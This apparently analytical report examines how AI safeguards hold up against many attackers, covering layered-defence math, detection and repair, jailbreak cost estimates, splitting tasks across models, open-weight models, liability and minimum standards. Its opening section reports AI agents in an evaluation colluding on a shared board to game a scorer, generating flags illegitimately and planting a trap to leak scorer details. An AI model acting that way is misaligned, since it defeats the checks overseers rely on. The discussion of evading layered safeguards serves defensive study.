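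The agents on the board were less independent than that. Many were copies of the same models, and some had the same task, so they probably had many of the same ideas. An agent that had become a coordinator complained in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts". It sent out about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had received work that came from it. Coordination like this raises the effective number of attackers by stopping them from repeating one another's work.

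#### Agents that didn't free ride

Hundreds of agents worked, whereas Chowdhury and colleagues' model would lead us to expect one to be active and the rest to be idle. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. For example, agents volunteered to take down the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether an easier one would load in its place.

METR found that agents joined in because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Many also had little to lose by helping. Coordinators recruited agents that had little budget left, or that believed the scorer would reject them anyway because they had already seen their flag illegitimately. Agents that give up little by contributing have less reason to wait for someone else to do the work, even if they care only about their own results.

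#### What the pooling achieved

Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, his summary of the joint report, that the agents took less than four hours to work out how to generate the flag for any task. They then spent days trying to make the flags look legitimate, because they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the first cheat would have worked. The mistaken belief spread through the board as efficiently as discoveries did, and the agents put a large pooled effort into a problem that didn't exist.

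By 13 July, when METR's study period ended, the agents had not found a general way around the check they imagined. METR thinks they reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One was a trap that sent information about the scorer back to the board after the agent that set it had finished. But METR is unsure how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Nobody ran the same agents without the board, so the case doesn't show how many agents working separately would have matched the 700.

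The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. A small part of the communication was missing. Misread or missing records could change the counts, but probably not the sequence in which single finds spread to hundreds of agents.

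## Can more layers keep pace with more attackers?

A developer that expects many attackers can add more layers of safeguards. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calculates how many layers make up for a given number of attackers. He has computer networks in mind, but his equations apply to any stack of safeguards that an attack has to get through.

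### Attempts that don't learn

For n independent layers that each have breach probability p, the whole stack has a breach probability of p^n. Over N independent attempts, the chance of at least one breach is therefore

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N.

The layers follow the total-effort rule here, and so do the attackers. When a breach is unlikely, L is close to N·p^n, so the number of attempts the stack can withstand at a given risk is

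N ≈ L/p^n.

If each layer lets through one attempt in ten, one more layer makes up for ten times as many attempts. Lohn's example uses much weaker layers, which fail 43% of the time. The table shows how many of them are needed to keep the chance of a breach at about one in a thousand.

| Attempts | Layers needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10 |
| 5 million | 27 |
| 5 trillion | 43 |

Each new layer adds its full resistance to the total, while N attempts subtract only ln N. Attackers therefore have to multiply their effort to cancel one more layer, whereas in Varian's model of attack each unit of the attacker's effort cancelled one unit of the defender's.

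Lohn gives every layer the same breach probability. This is a cautious assumption because, for a given average breach probability, a stack is weakest when its layers are equal. For example, two layers with breach probabilities of 0 and 1 average 0.5, but no attack gets past both.

More layers also mean more false refusals. If 27 layers each independently refuse 1% of harmless requests, the stack refuses 24% of them. Lohn also notes that many layers may slow work down or annoy users.

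Defenders don't gain at every scale either. Suppose each layer fails to stop 80% of attempts, and attackers make 100 attempts for every layer. On average, 80 attempts succeed against one layer, 164 against four and 107 against ten. Against forty layers, about one attempt succeeds in every two rounds of 4,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found this pattern in simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software flaws, where growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender once investment is high enough.

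### An attacker who remembers

A real attacker may use what worked in one attempt to improve the next. Lohn begins with an extreme case in which each layer stops the first probe, but the attacker then knows exactly how to beat that layer. In that case, three layers would last six attempts.

In his more general version, the attacker needs luck to beat a layer for the first time, with probability p at each try. After that the layer stays beaten. The average number of attempts is

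n(1 − p)/p.

Take three layers that each let through one attempt in a hundred. Independent attempts succeed once in a million, so attackers need a million on average. The learning attacker needs 3 × 99 = 297. (The formula counts only failures, and his successes add at most three more.)

A combination lock with three dials, each numbered from 0 to 99, works the same way. It has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right number, a thief can set the dials one at a time in at most 300 tries.

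| Layers at p = 0.01 | Independent attempts needed | Failed attempts by a learning attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 198 |
| 3 | 1 million | 297 |
| 5 | 10 billion | 495 |
| 10 | 100 billion billion | 990 |

Each layer multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs if the attempts are independent, but only adds to it if the attacker learns from earlier attempts. Against a learning attacker, a tenth layer adds 99 attempts, the same number the first layer added.

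Learning also changes the aggregation rule. Suppose one pair of layers has breach probabilities of 0.01 and 0.01, and another has 0.001 and 0.1. An independent attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past either pair. But a learning attacker fails 198 times on average before getting past the equal pair and 1,008 times before getting past the unequal one, with 999 of those failures on the harder layer. The hardest layer accounts for nearly all of the attacker's work, so the stack behaves almost as it would under the best-shot rule.

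A developer on a budget should therefore spend it differently. In the earlier paper *Defense in Depth*, Lohn (2019) assumed that a layer's price is roughly inversely proportional to its breach probability. On that assumption, and ignoring his allowance that even the best layer sometimes fails, the money for one layer with a breach probability of 0.01 would also buy ten at 0.1 or 37 at 0.37.

| What the money buys | Chance that one independent attempt succeeds | Failed attempts by a learning attacker |
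|---|---|---|
| 1 layer at 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 10 layers at 0.1 | 1 in 10 billion | 90 |
| 37 layers at 0.37 | about 1 in 10 quadrillion | 63 |

Spreading the money over many weak layers gives very strong protection against attackers who don't learn from their attempts, but slightly less protection than a single strong layer against those who do.

In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues beat an experimental pipeline of AI safeguards one stage at a time. Lohn has been less hopeful in print than his equations for independent attempts might suggest. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises an op-ed in which he warns that defence in depth breaks down against attackers who adapt and work at large scale.

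### Catching the attacker on the way

Layers can still stop a learning attacker if the defender sometimes catches him. Suppose every attempt carries a probability d of detection, and detection ends the attack. The attacker then has to stay unnoticed through all his failed attempts, which happens with probability

(1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p).

With the three layers at p = 0.01 and a detection rate of only 1%, the attacker gets through unnoticed 5% of the time. A fourth layer lowers this to 1.9%. The effect of extra layers compounds again, because each layer adds attempts and each attempt multiplies his chance of staying hidden by 0.99.

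If N_A separate attackers try, the chance that at least one gets through is

L = 1 − (1 − (1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p))^(N_A).

In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers of defense. Each layer takes 20 attempts to beat on average, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. Getting through all the layers takes an average of 15 × 19 = 285 failed attempts, and the chance that an attacker makes that many without being detected is about 1 in 2.2 million. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 succeeds is 4.4%.

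When p and d are both small, Lohn reduces this to a condition for a workable defence:

nd/p − ln(N_A) > 1.

The attacker makes about n/p attempts, so nd/p is roughly the number of times the defender would catch him on the way through if he could carry on regardless. That number has to exceed the logarithm of the size of the crowd. In the example it is 15 against 11.5, a margin of 3.5. A margin of exactly 1 would not be safe, since it corresponds to a 31% chance of a breach. At 3 the chance is 5% and at 5 it is 0.7%, and Lohn says that an acceptable risk requires a margin a few points above 1. (The shortcut is slightly optimistic and gives 3% for his example.)

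Doubling the number of attackers raises the chance of a breach from 4.4% to 8.6%. Doubling the number of layers, the attempts needed per layer or the detection rate lowers it to one or two in a hundred million. The defender can therefore choose whichever is cheapest.

Few AI services have 15 layers. Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls and safety training, plus offline monitoring, which looks for misuse after the fact and so counts toward the detection rate, d. At a 5% detection rate, three layers that each took 20 attempts to beat would let one attacker in twenty through unnoticed, and a crowd of 100,000 would be certain to get in. If each layer took 100 attempts, the chance of anyone in the crowd getting in would be 2.4%, which is lower than with Lohn's fifteen layers.

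Lohn also measures delay in time instead of attempts. If a defender on average takes as long to find an intruder as the intruder takes to beat one layer, 21 layers keep the chance of a breach at one in a thousand against a million attacks, and 35 do so against a trillion. If attackers became twice as fast and defenders didn't, the defender would need twice as many layers in each case. Relative speed therefore matters far more than the number of attackers. Defenders can gain time by requiring human approval for risky actions, slowing down file transfers or locking accounts.

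### Attacks that beat every layer at once

All of these results assume that the layers fail independently, but AI safeguards do not when researchers test them together. Lohn's 2019 paper accounts for this by multiplying the breach probability by a factor f for each layer after the first, giving f^(n−1)·p^n. If p is 0.1 and f is 2, each added layer misses two in ten of the attacks that reach it instead of one in ten. Layers still keep pace easily, because about 1.4 more layers offset ten times as many attempts.

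This adjustment is too generous if the attacks that beat two layers are also the ones most likely to beat the third. In the worst case, a few attacks beat everything. Lohn's papers contain no such case, but it is simple to work out. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 succeeds against all layers at once, perhaps because every layer takes it for a harmless request. The chance that 10,000 attempts produce at least one breach is then

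1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%,

however many layers there are. The table adds this shared failure to layers that otherwise fail independently, one time in ten each.

| Layers | Chance of a breach in 10,000 attempts, independent layers | With the shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 4 | 63% | 86% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 67% |
| 6 | 1% | 64% |
| 8 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 20 | practically 0 | 63% |

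The shared failure works like a second route with a resistance of 9.2. By the weakest-link rule, the whole system's resistance can't exceed 9.2, however many layers the first route has. Nearly all the developer's effort beyond the fifth layer is wasted.

The same failure would also undermine the defense in Lohn's 15-layer example. With a 5% detection rate, an attacker makes about 20 attempts before the defender catches him. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past every layer, about 0.2% of attackers succeed, or roughly 200 out of 100,000. To bring the chance of any breach back to 5%, the shared failure would have to occur no more than once in about 40 million attempts.

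No test by people could confirm a rate that low. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the think tank Center for a New American Security, Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found no universal jailbreak, though they did find narrower ones. If the attempts were independent, this shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1.5 in 100,000. At that upper limit, the 2 million attempts in Lohn's example would still produce about 30 universal jailbreaks.

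Technically separate layers can still miss the same attacks, as Littlewood and Strigini showed for intrusion detection. After a claimed jailbreak of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said that getting past the model's refusals does not disable its other safeguards, SecurityWeek reported. That does not ensure that the other safeguards will catch what the refusals miss.

### Repair and sharing

In Lohn's model, catching an attacker reveals which layers he has beaten, and the defender repairs all of them. If the attacker comes back, he counts as a new attacker.

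Suppose the developer closes the attacker's account but repairs nothing, and the attacker opens another and continues where he left off. In the 15-layer example, he still makes his 285 failed attempts, and the defence only forces him to replace the 14 or so accounts he loses along the way. With full repair, his chance of getting through would be 1 in 2.2 million.

Repairing layers one at a time, while attackers go on breaking others, works only against a few attackers. Lohn's 2019 paper shows that the number of layers must then exceed

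N × (time to find and fix a layer)/(time to break one).

If an attacker needs ten days to beat a layer and the defender needs one day to fix it, ten attackers require more than one layer and a thousand require more than a hundred. The number of layers needed now rises in proportion to the number of attackers instead of with its logarithm. Lohn calls this "playing whack-a-mole" and considers it untenable for an organisation with many enemies, unless the organisation can delay them for a long time and repair layers very quickly.

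Sharing among attackers has a similar effect. Lohn leaves it out, reasoning that attackers would mostly keep the flaws they find to themselves so that defenders couldn't fix them. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face shared theirs for days. When attackers share, once one of them gets through a layer, the others can too, and they can still use what a caught attacker learned. The 285 attempts could then come from 285 people who each try once.

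How much attackers gain from sharing what they find depends on repair. If catching any member of the group leads the developer to fix everything the group has found, one capture undoes everyone's progress, and the group has no better chance of a clean run than a single attacker. Lohn's model assumes that a repair made after one attack does nothing against the others, and it is too pessimistic to the extent that it leaves out this benefit. The case against layers therefore weakens as repair becomes more complete.

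Detection can even help an attacker who knows it has happened. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group whose methods match Russian state espionage. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, then modified and rebuilt it until they no longer did. Lohn's attacker loses everything when detected, but this group used each detection to decide what to change. Anthropic argues that such automation shifts the burden of detection back onto defenders.

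### What Anthropic publishes

Lohn's equations need a detection rate, a repair time and the number of attempts it takes to beat each layer. Anthropic publishes related figures, the numbers of accounts it banned in each half-year, in *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the January and July 2026 editions of the latter.

| Period | Accounts banned |
|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million |
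| January to June 2025 | 690,000 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but this doesn't show that detection improved. A detection rate is the share of all attempts that the company caught, and nobody knows how many attempts attackers made. The totals also cover much more than jailbreaks. According to its help pages, Anthropic bans people for creating an account from an unsupported country and for breaking its terms of service. More attackers, more automated accounts or stricter enforcement of the location rule could each have caused part of the rise.

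Appeals give some indication of how often detection harms honest users. In the first half of 2026, users appealed 398,000 bans and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of them, or 11%. In the second half of 2024, it reversed 1,500 of 36,000, or 4%. If a service raised its detection rate by suspending accounts more readily, and one harmless request in 10,000 led to a suspension, it would suspend a thousand honest users a day at 10 million harmless requests a day.

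A single blocked request is weak evidence against a user. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin lowers p, but a larger share of blocked users are then innocent, which makes attackers harder to identify.

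#### How fast repairs arrive

Fable 5 also provides an example of how long a repair can take. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government restricted access to it after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards, and Anthropic took it offline for everyone. On 30 June, 18 days after the government's order, Anthropic announced a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Access resumed the next day.

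It is unclear how serious the flaw was. CNAS, writing while the model was still offline, called the severity contested. Anthropic says the technique exposed only capabilities that weaker models also had.

The repair was narrower than the one in Lohn's model. The 99% figure applies to one technique, and a new variant might do better against the same classifier. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so each repair of this kind makes the layer interfere more with legitimate use. Taking the model offline kept attackers from using the flaw in the meantime, but only by cutting off all users.

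For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic now plans to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks by severity, which covers several of the conditions in Lohn's model. A technique that is already public scores higher than one a trusted researcher has kept secret. Anthropic may also raise the rating if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak combines with other unfixed ones to do more harm. An attacker who already has part of a method and needs only the rest is the learning attacker in Lohn's model.

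Some misuse lasts much longer than the model would allow. In one case in the September 2026 misuse report, criminals stole an AI access key from a victim's software supplier and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases, not typical ones. Still, in Lohn's time-based version of the model, if an intruder needs an hour per layer and the defender takes three weeks to find them, a 99% chance of capture requires about 2,300 layers. If the defender takes an hour, five layers are enough.

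### Telling users which layer refused them

The learning attacker in Lohn's model has to know which layers he has beaten. If a refusal looks the same whichever layer it comes from, he can't keep the part of an attempt that worked and change the rest. In the ideal case, his attempts are independent again, and he needs a million tries to beat the three layers at p = 0.01 instead of 297. Hiding the source of a refusal may therefore improve security more than adding several layers, and it costs almost nothing to run.

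Partial secrecy still helps, though much less than complete secrecy. If the attacker can recognise refusals from the first layer but can't tell the other two apart, he beats the first in about 100 attempts and then needs about 10,000 more to beat the other two together.

CNAS describes a method, developed by AISI in February 2026, that improves its attacks using only the responses an outside user can see. Hiding the source of a refusal therefore slows an attacker's learning but doesn't prevent it, and nobody has published a measurement of the slowdown. A developer would still need to detect attacks and repair weaknesses.

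Secrecy also hurts honest users, who can't tell whether to reword a request, appeal or give up. People react worse when the company hides the restriction itself. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic reversed hidden limits on the model after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

Under Lohn's model, developers have a reason to hide which layer refused a request but no reason to hide the refusal itself, so a compromise is possible. Anthropic now notifies users when its classifiers block a Fable 5 request and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the model's own refusals look different, an attacker can infer from the notice that a classifier stopped him. A developer could prevent this by giving the same notice, with the same general reason, for every refusal.

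## Does the least protected AI model set the risk for all?

Extra layers, faster repairs and uniform refusals protect only one company's model, and an attacker whom that model refuses can take the same request to another company. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the security of the whole ecosystem therefore depends greatly on its "weakest collection of reachable, frontier models". The companies would then be like the landowners on Anarchia, who all depend on the lowest dyke. Each company also decides for itself how much to spend, so incentives matter in a way they didn't for the layers of a single model.

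### The easiest model that can do the job

Models differ in ability as well as in safeguards, and a model that can't do a task is useless to an attacker however weak its safeguards are. For any harmful task, the market's protection is the lowest resistance among the models that are capable enough to do it. Here are three imaginary models:

| Model | Capability score | Resistance | Chance that one attempt succeeds |
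|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 9 | 0.01% |
| B | 155 | 3 | 5% |
| C | 150 | 0 | 100% |

If a task needs a score of 148, the attacker uses C and always succeeds. If it needs 152, he has to use B. A's safeguards make a difference only for tasks that need more than 155. If someone releases a fourth model with a score of 160 and no safeguards, A's safeguards no longer make a difference for any task.

Model C resembles open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer of such a model can't monitor users, ban accounts or withdraw copies after release, and that users can often undo its refusal training. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal.

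How long A's safeguards matter depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyberattack skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months across all abilities in May 2026, and of 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks in October. AISI's and Epoch AI's cyber figures come from different tests and models, so they don't show that the gap has widened again.

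Public tests may also overstate the capabilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models* compared public with private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, was significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 then overtook GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the US leaders, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive cyber work.

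For some tasks, it no longer matters that open models lag behind closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. A closed model's refusal to do this no longer keeps the ability from an attacker who is willing to run GLM-5.3.

A jailbreak might also make a model less capable. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of different strengths. The smallest, Haiku 4.5, lost about a third of its performance on average, but more capable models lost less, and the most advanced jailbreaks caused almost no loss.

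### Splitting a task between models

In 2024, Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed that an attacker can combine AI models to do a task that no single one of them would do. The attacker gives the difficult steps that look harmless to a capable model with good safeguards, and the easy steps that are plainly harmful to a weaker model with poor safeguards.

In the example, only A can do a task that needs a score of 158, so the task has a resistance of 9. But suppose the task is split into a difficult step that looks innocent and a harmful step that needs a score of only 145. A answers the first because it looks innocent, C answers the second, and the resistance falls from 9 to 0. The capability condition therefore applies to each step separately, and a market can be less safe than its least protected model capable of the whole task.

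Splitting a request into harmless-looking parts also works within one conversation. *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that this was one of five attack strategies that accounted for most of the results in tests by the technology company Cisco. In a single conversation, one company can see all the parts, but when an attacker spreads them over several companies, none can see the whole request unless they share information about their users.

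### What it costs to find a way in

FAR.AI has tried to put a price on each model's safeguards. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. They combined these at random into 1,000 complete attacks, and an experienced attacker put together another 500 by hand. They tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of those domains.

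Random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 500 expert combinations produced 385 on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Neither set produced any on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

#### From jailbreaks to dollars

The simplest price is the money spent on testing a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. That gives $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would spend to find his first jailbreak if he tests combinations one at a time. He tries each on 8 requests and drops it unless at least half work. He then tests the survivors on up to 103 requests, enough to be fairly sure that a combination is reliable. His expected cost is

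price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates.

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 5% of combinations survive the first test and 1% really work. If an attacker makes 8 attempts on every combination and 95 more on each survivor, he averages 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per combination. He goes through about 100 combinations to find one that works, which costs about $128.

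The correction compares the techniques in each pair of working jailbreaks. If all ten use the same main technique, each with a different second one, any two jailbreaks use three techniques between them and share one, an overlap of ⅓. The ten then count as 2.5 separate jailbreaks under the formula, which multiplies the cost by 10/2.5 = 4, to $510.

This correction doesn't quite fit the attacker it describes. Someone who picks combinations at random from this pool finds a working one just as quickly whether the ten that work are variants of one idea or ten different ideas. Near-duplicates matter more to the developer, who may be able to stop all ten with one repair. The corrected price is probably a better sign of how deep a model's weakness goes than of what an attacker would pay.

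| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

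The method changes which of Grok's domains looks weakest. Cyber was the cheapest by the simple average, at $24, but with the correction it was the most expensive of the four domains in which the random search found anything. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

The $14,200 figure reflects the limit of the search. If 1,000 combinations all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work, and $14,200 is the cost of finding a working one at that rate. The figure is the same in every cell where the search found nothing, so it can't be used to compare Fable 5 with Sol, or Grok's biology safeguards with Fable 5's.

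#### One market, several minimums

An attacker could get help with a chemical weapon from the least protected of the four models for about $100, but help with a biological weapon would cost more than $14,200 on any of them. The market's minimum level of protection therefore differs by domain. Part of the reason may be an outer filter that blocks requests before they reach the model. When Timm and colleagues sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak, such filters stopped at least 80% of the biological requests on all four models, but none of the cyber requests on Grok and Gemini.

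The poorly protected models were also capable. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 156.6 on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities and GPT-5.5 scores 158.2, a much smaller gap than the 8 points between open-weight and closed models. Yet FAR.AI's attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Gemini and none on GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 is still not secure, since experts at the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for it. FAR.AI's attacks are all fixed in advance, whereas an expert can change an attack in response to the model's answers. In Cisco's tests of 15 models, attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in about 18% of single prompts and 73% of longer conversations in which the attacker adapted. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts, but attacks on it succeeded in only about 8% of conversations, the lowest rate of any model tested.

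Even one model can have several levels of protection. In Cisco's conversations, attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88% of the time without its reasoning mode and about half as often with it, so an attacker would switch reasoning off. Timm and colleagues ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning set to high, which they call a conservative choice. At a lower setting, those models may cost less to break into than the table suggests.

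### Who bears the harm

Under the weakest-link rule, the lowest level of protection determines how secure everyone is, whereas the weakest-target rule assumes that only the least protected party is harmed. Misuse of AI can fit either rule, depending on whose losses you count. If someone uses the least protected AI model to attack a hospital, patients suffer even if they have never used that model, and other companies' safeguards don't help them. But any damage to the model's reputation falls mainly on the company that made it.

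Even for the public, prompt injection is closer to a weakest-target problem, because the harm usually falls on whoever runs the agent. Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of prompt injection risks in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers given 15 tries compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A firm that uses Argon is therefore much safer from these attacks than one that uses Nemotron, whatever models other firms use.

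A developer can lose sales over a jailbreak even when its rivals' models are less protected. Anthropic lost almost three weeks of sales of Fable 5 after a jailbreak reported in June 2026. A month later, FAR.AI could break two rivals' models for under $300 each.

#### Liability

Who bears the harm determines which of the two games the companies play. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and each unit of protection costs a company 1. An attacker always picks the less protected model and succeeds with probability e^(−x), where x is that model's protection. A successful misuse does 100 of damage, 5 to the company whose model was used and 95 to third parties. The total cost of protection and expected damage is lowest if both companies set protection at 3.91.

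| Who pays for the damage | Protection each company chooses | Chance of misuse | Total cost of protection and damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers bear 95, the company bears 5 | random, between 1.61 and 2.61 | 11% | 15.9 |
| The company whose model he used pays all 100 | random, between 4.61 and 5.61 | 0.6% | 11.2 |
| Both companies pay half | any equal levels from 0 to 3.91 | 100% to 2% | 100 to 9.8 |
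| Lowest total cost | 3.91 each | 2% | 9.8 |

In the first two cases, the companies are playing a weakest-target game, so neither settles on a fixed level of protection. Under full liability, each company has more to lose from being the weakest target, and both spend slightly too much. If they split the cost equally, they are in a weakest-link game with a range of equilibria. The best of these is ideal, but another is for both companies to do nothing.

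Making the company whose model the attacker used pay for the damage therefore looks safer than sharing the bill, provided a court can identify the model. This would be hard with open-weight models, which people can run on private machines that nobody monitors, and harder still if the attacker split the task between several models. The threat of liability would also have less effect on a developer that has few assets or is beyond the court's reach.

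### A minimum standard

If the weakest-link rule applies, a minimum standard has to cover the least protected capable model, and a standard that only the leading developers meet achieves little. This requirement is stricter than the minimum that Hastings and Sethumadhavan studied, because the criminals in their study couldn't tell careless companies from careful ones, whereas anyone with an account can test an AI model.

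FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires a model to have up-to-date safeguards that keep any known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The standard covers only fixed attacks, and FAR.AI says that it requires nothing beyond defences that several developers already use. If a model fails, someone can break it with methods that competitors have already learned to stop, though passing doesn't show that a model is secure. Because the standard tests results, a company can't meet it by spending money on the wrong defences. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI services.

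Voluntary commitments are less likely to reach the weakest company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* says the leading companies' safety frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

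Open-weight models are harder for any standard to address. A developer could pass FAR.AI's test on the day of release, and users could then remove the safeguards that passed it. For such models, a standard would have to limit what the model can do, or which models a company may release. Either limit would also hurt defenders, who use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

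If only developers' own losses mattered, the case for a standard would be weaker, since every company would have a reason to protect itself. Customers would still need a way to compare models, which public rankings provide.

### Do a leader's extra safeguards help?

Taken alone, the weakest-link rule implies that a company with a well-protected model does not make the public safer by protecting it further. Attackers switch to less protected models, as card fraudsters went elsewhere when British banks introduced PINs. Meanwhile, honest users put up with more refusals.

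A draft rating scheme from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, partly adopts the view that the least protected model sets the risk for all. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it gives an attacker nothing better than existing tools, including less protected models, already offer.

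Scoring a jailbreak by how much help it adds beyond what other models offer is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it could mislead an industry. If two models are equally easy to jailbreak, each developer can truthfully give its own jailbreak a zero because the other model offers the same help. If neither developer then fixes its model, the attacker can still use either one. The developers are like two landowners whose dykes are tied for lowest. The Forum does say that a zero doesn't mean developers should ignore the problem.

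Safeguards on the most capable model matter most when no other model can do a task. AISI describes the time open-weight models take to catch up as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar abilities without the same safeguards. A jailbreak that anyone can find for $58 would remove most of that time. Those safeguards may still help after another model gains some of the same abilities, because an attacker who has to use that model may get a less capable assistant.

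Extra safeguards can also stop attackers who don't know which model is easiest to misuse. FAR.AI notes that an attacker who tries several models may give up, settle for something less harmful or attract enough attention to get caught. For example, an attacker might try four equally capable models in random order, where some always refuse and the rest always comply. Each refusal carries a 30% chance that he gives up or gets caught.

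| Models that always refuse | Attackers who succeed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 93% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 0% |

The first company to protect its model stops 7% of attackers, and the last stops 63%. This is one of the "weaker link" cases that Cornes and Hartley described. A public ranking of model security moves the market back towards a pure weakest-link case, because attackers can use it to start with the least protected model. FAR.AI withholds the details of its successful jailbreaks, so attackers must find their own, but it estimates that they could find the building blocks of some of those jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching.

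None of these studies measures how many refused attackers move to another model, and the 30% in the example is an assumption. If most of them give up, a leader's safeguards prevent much of the harm that people would otherwise do with its model. If nearly all move on, the leader does more for the public by making its methods easy for others to copy. Timm and colleagues write that the strongest safeguards they tested appear to have taken more than a year of repeated improvement, and companies that start now can use methods the leaders have already published.
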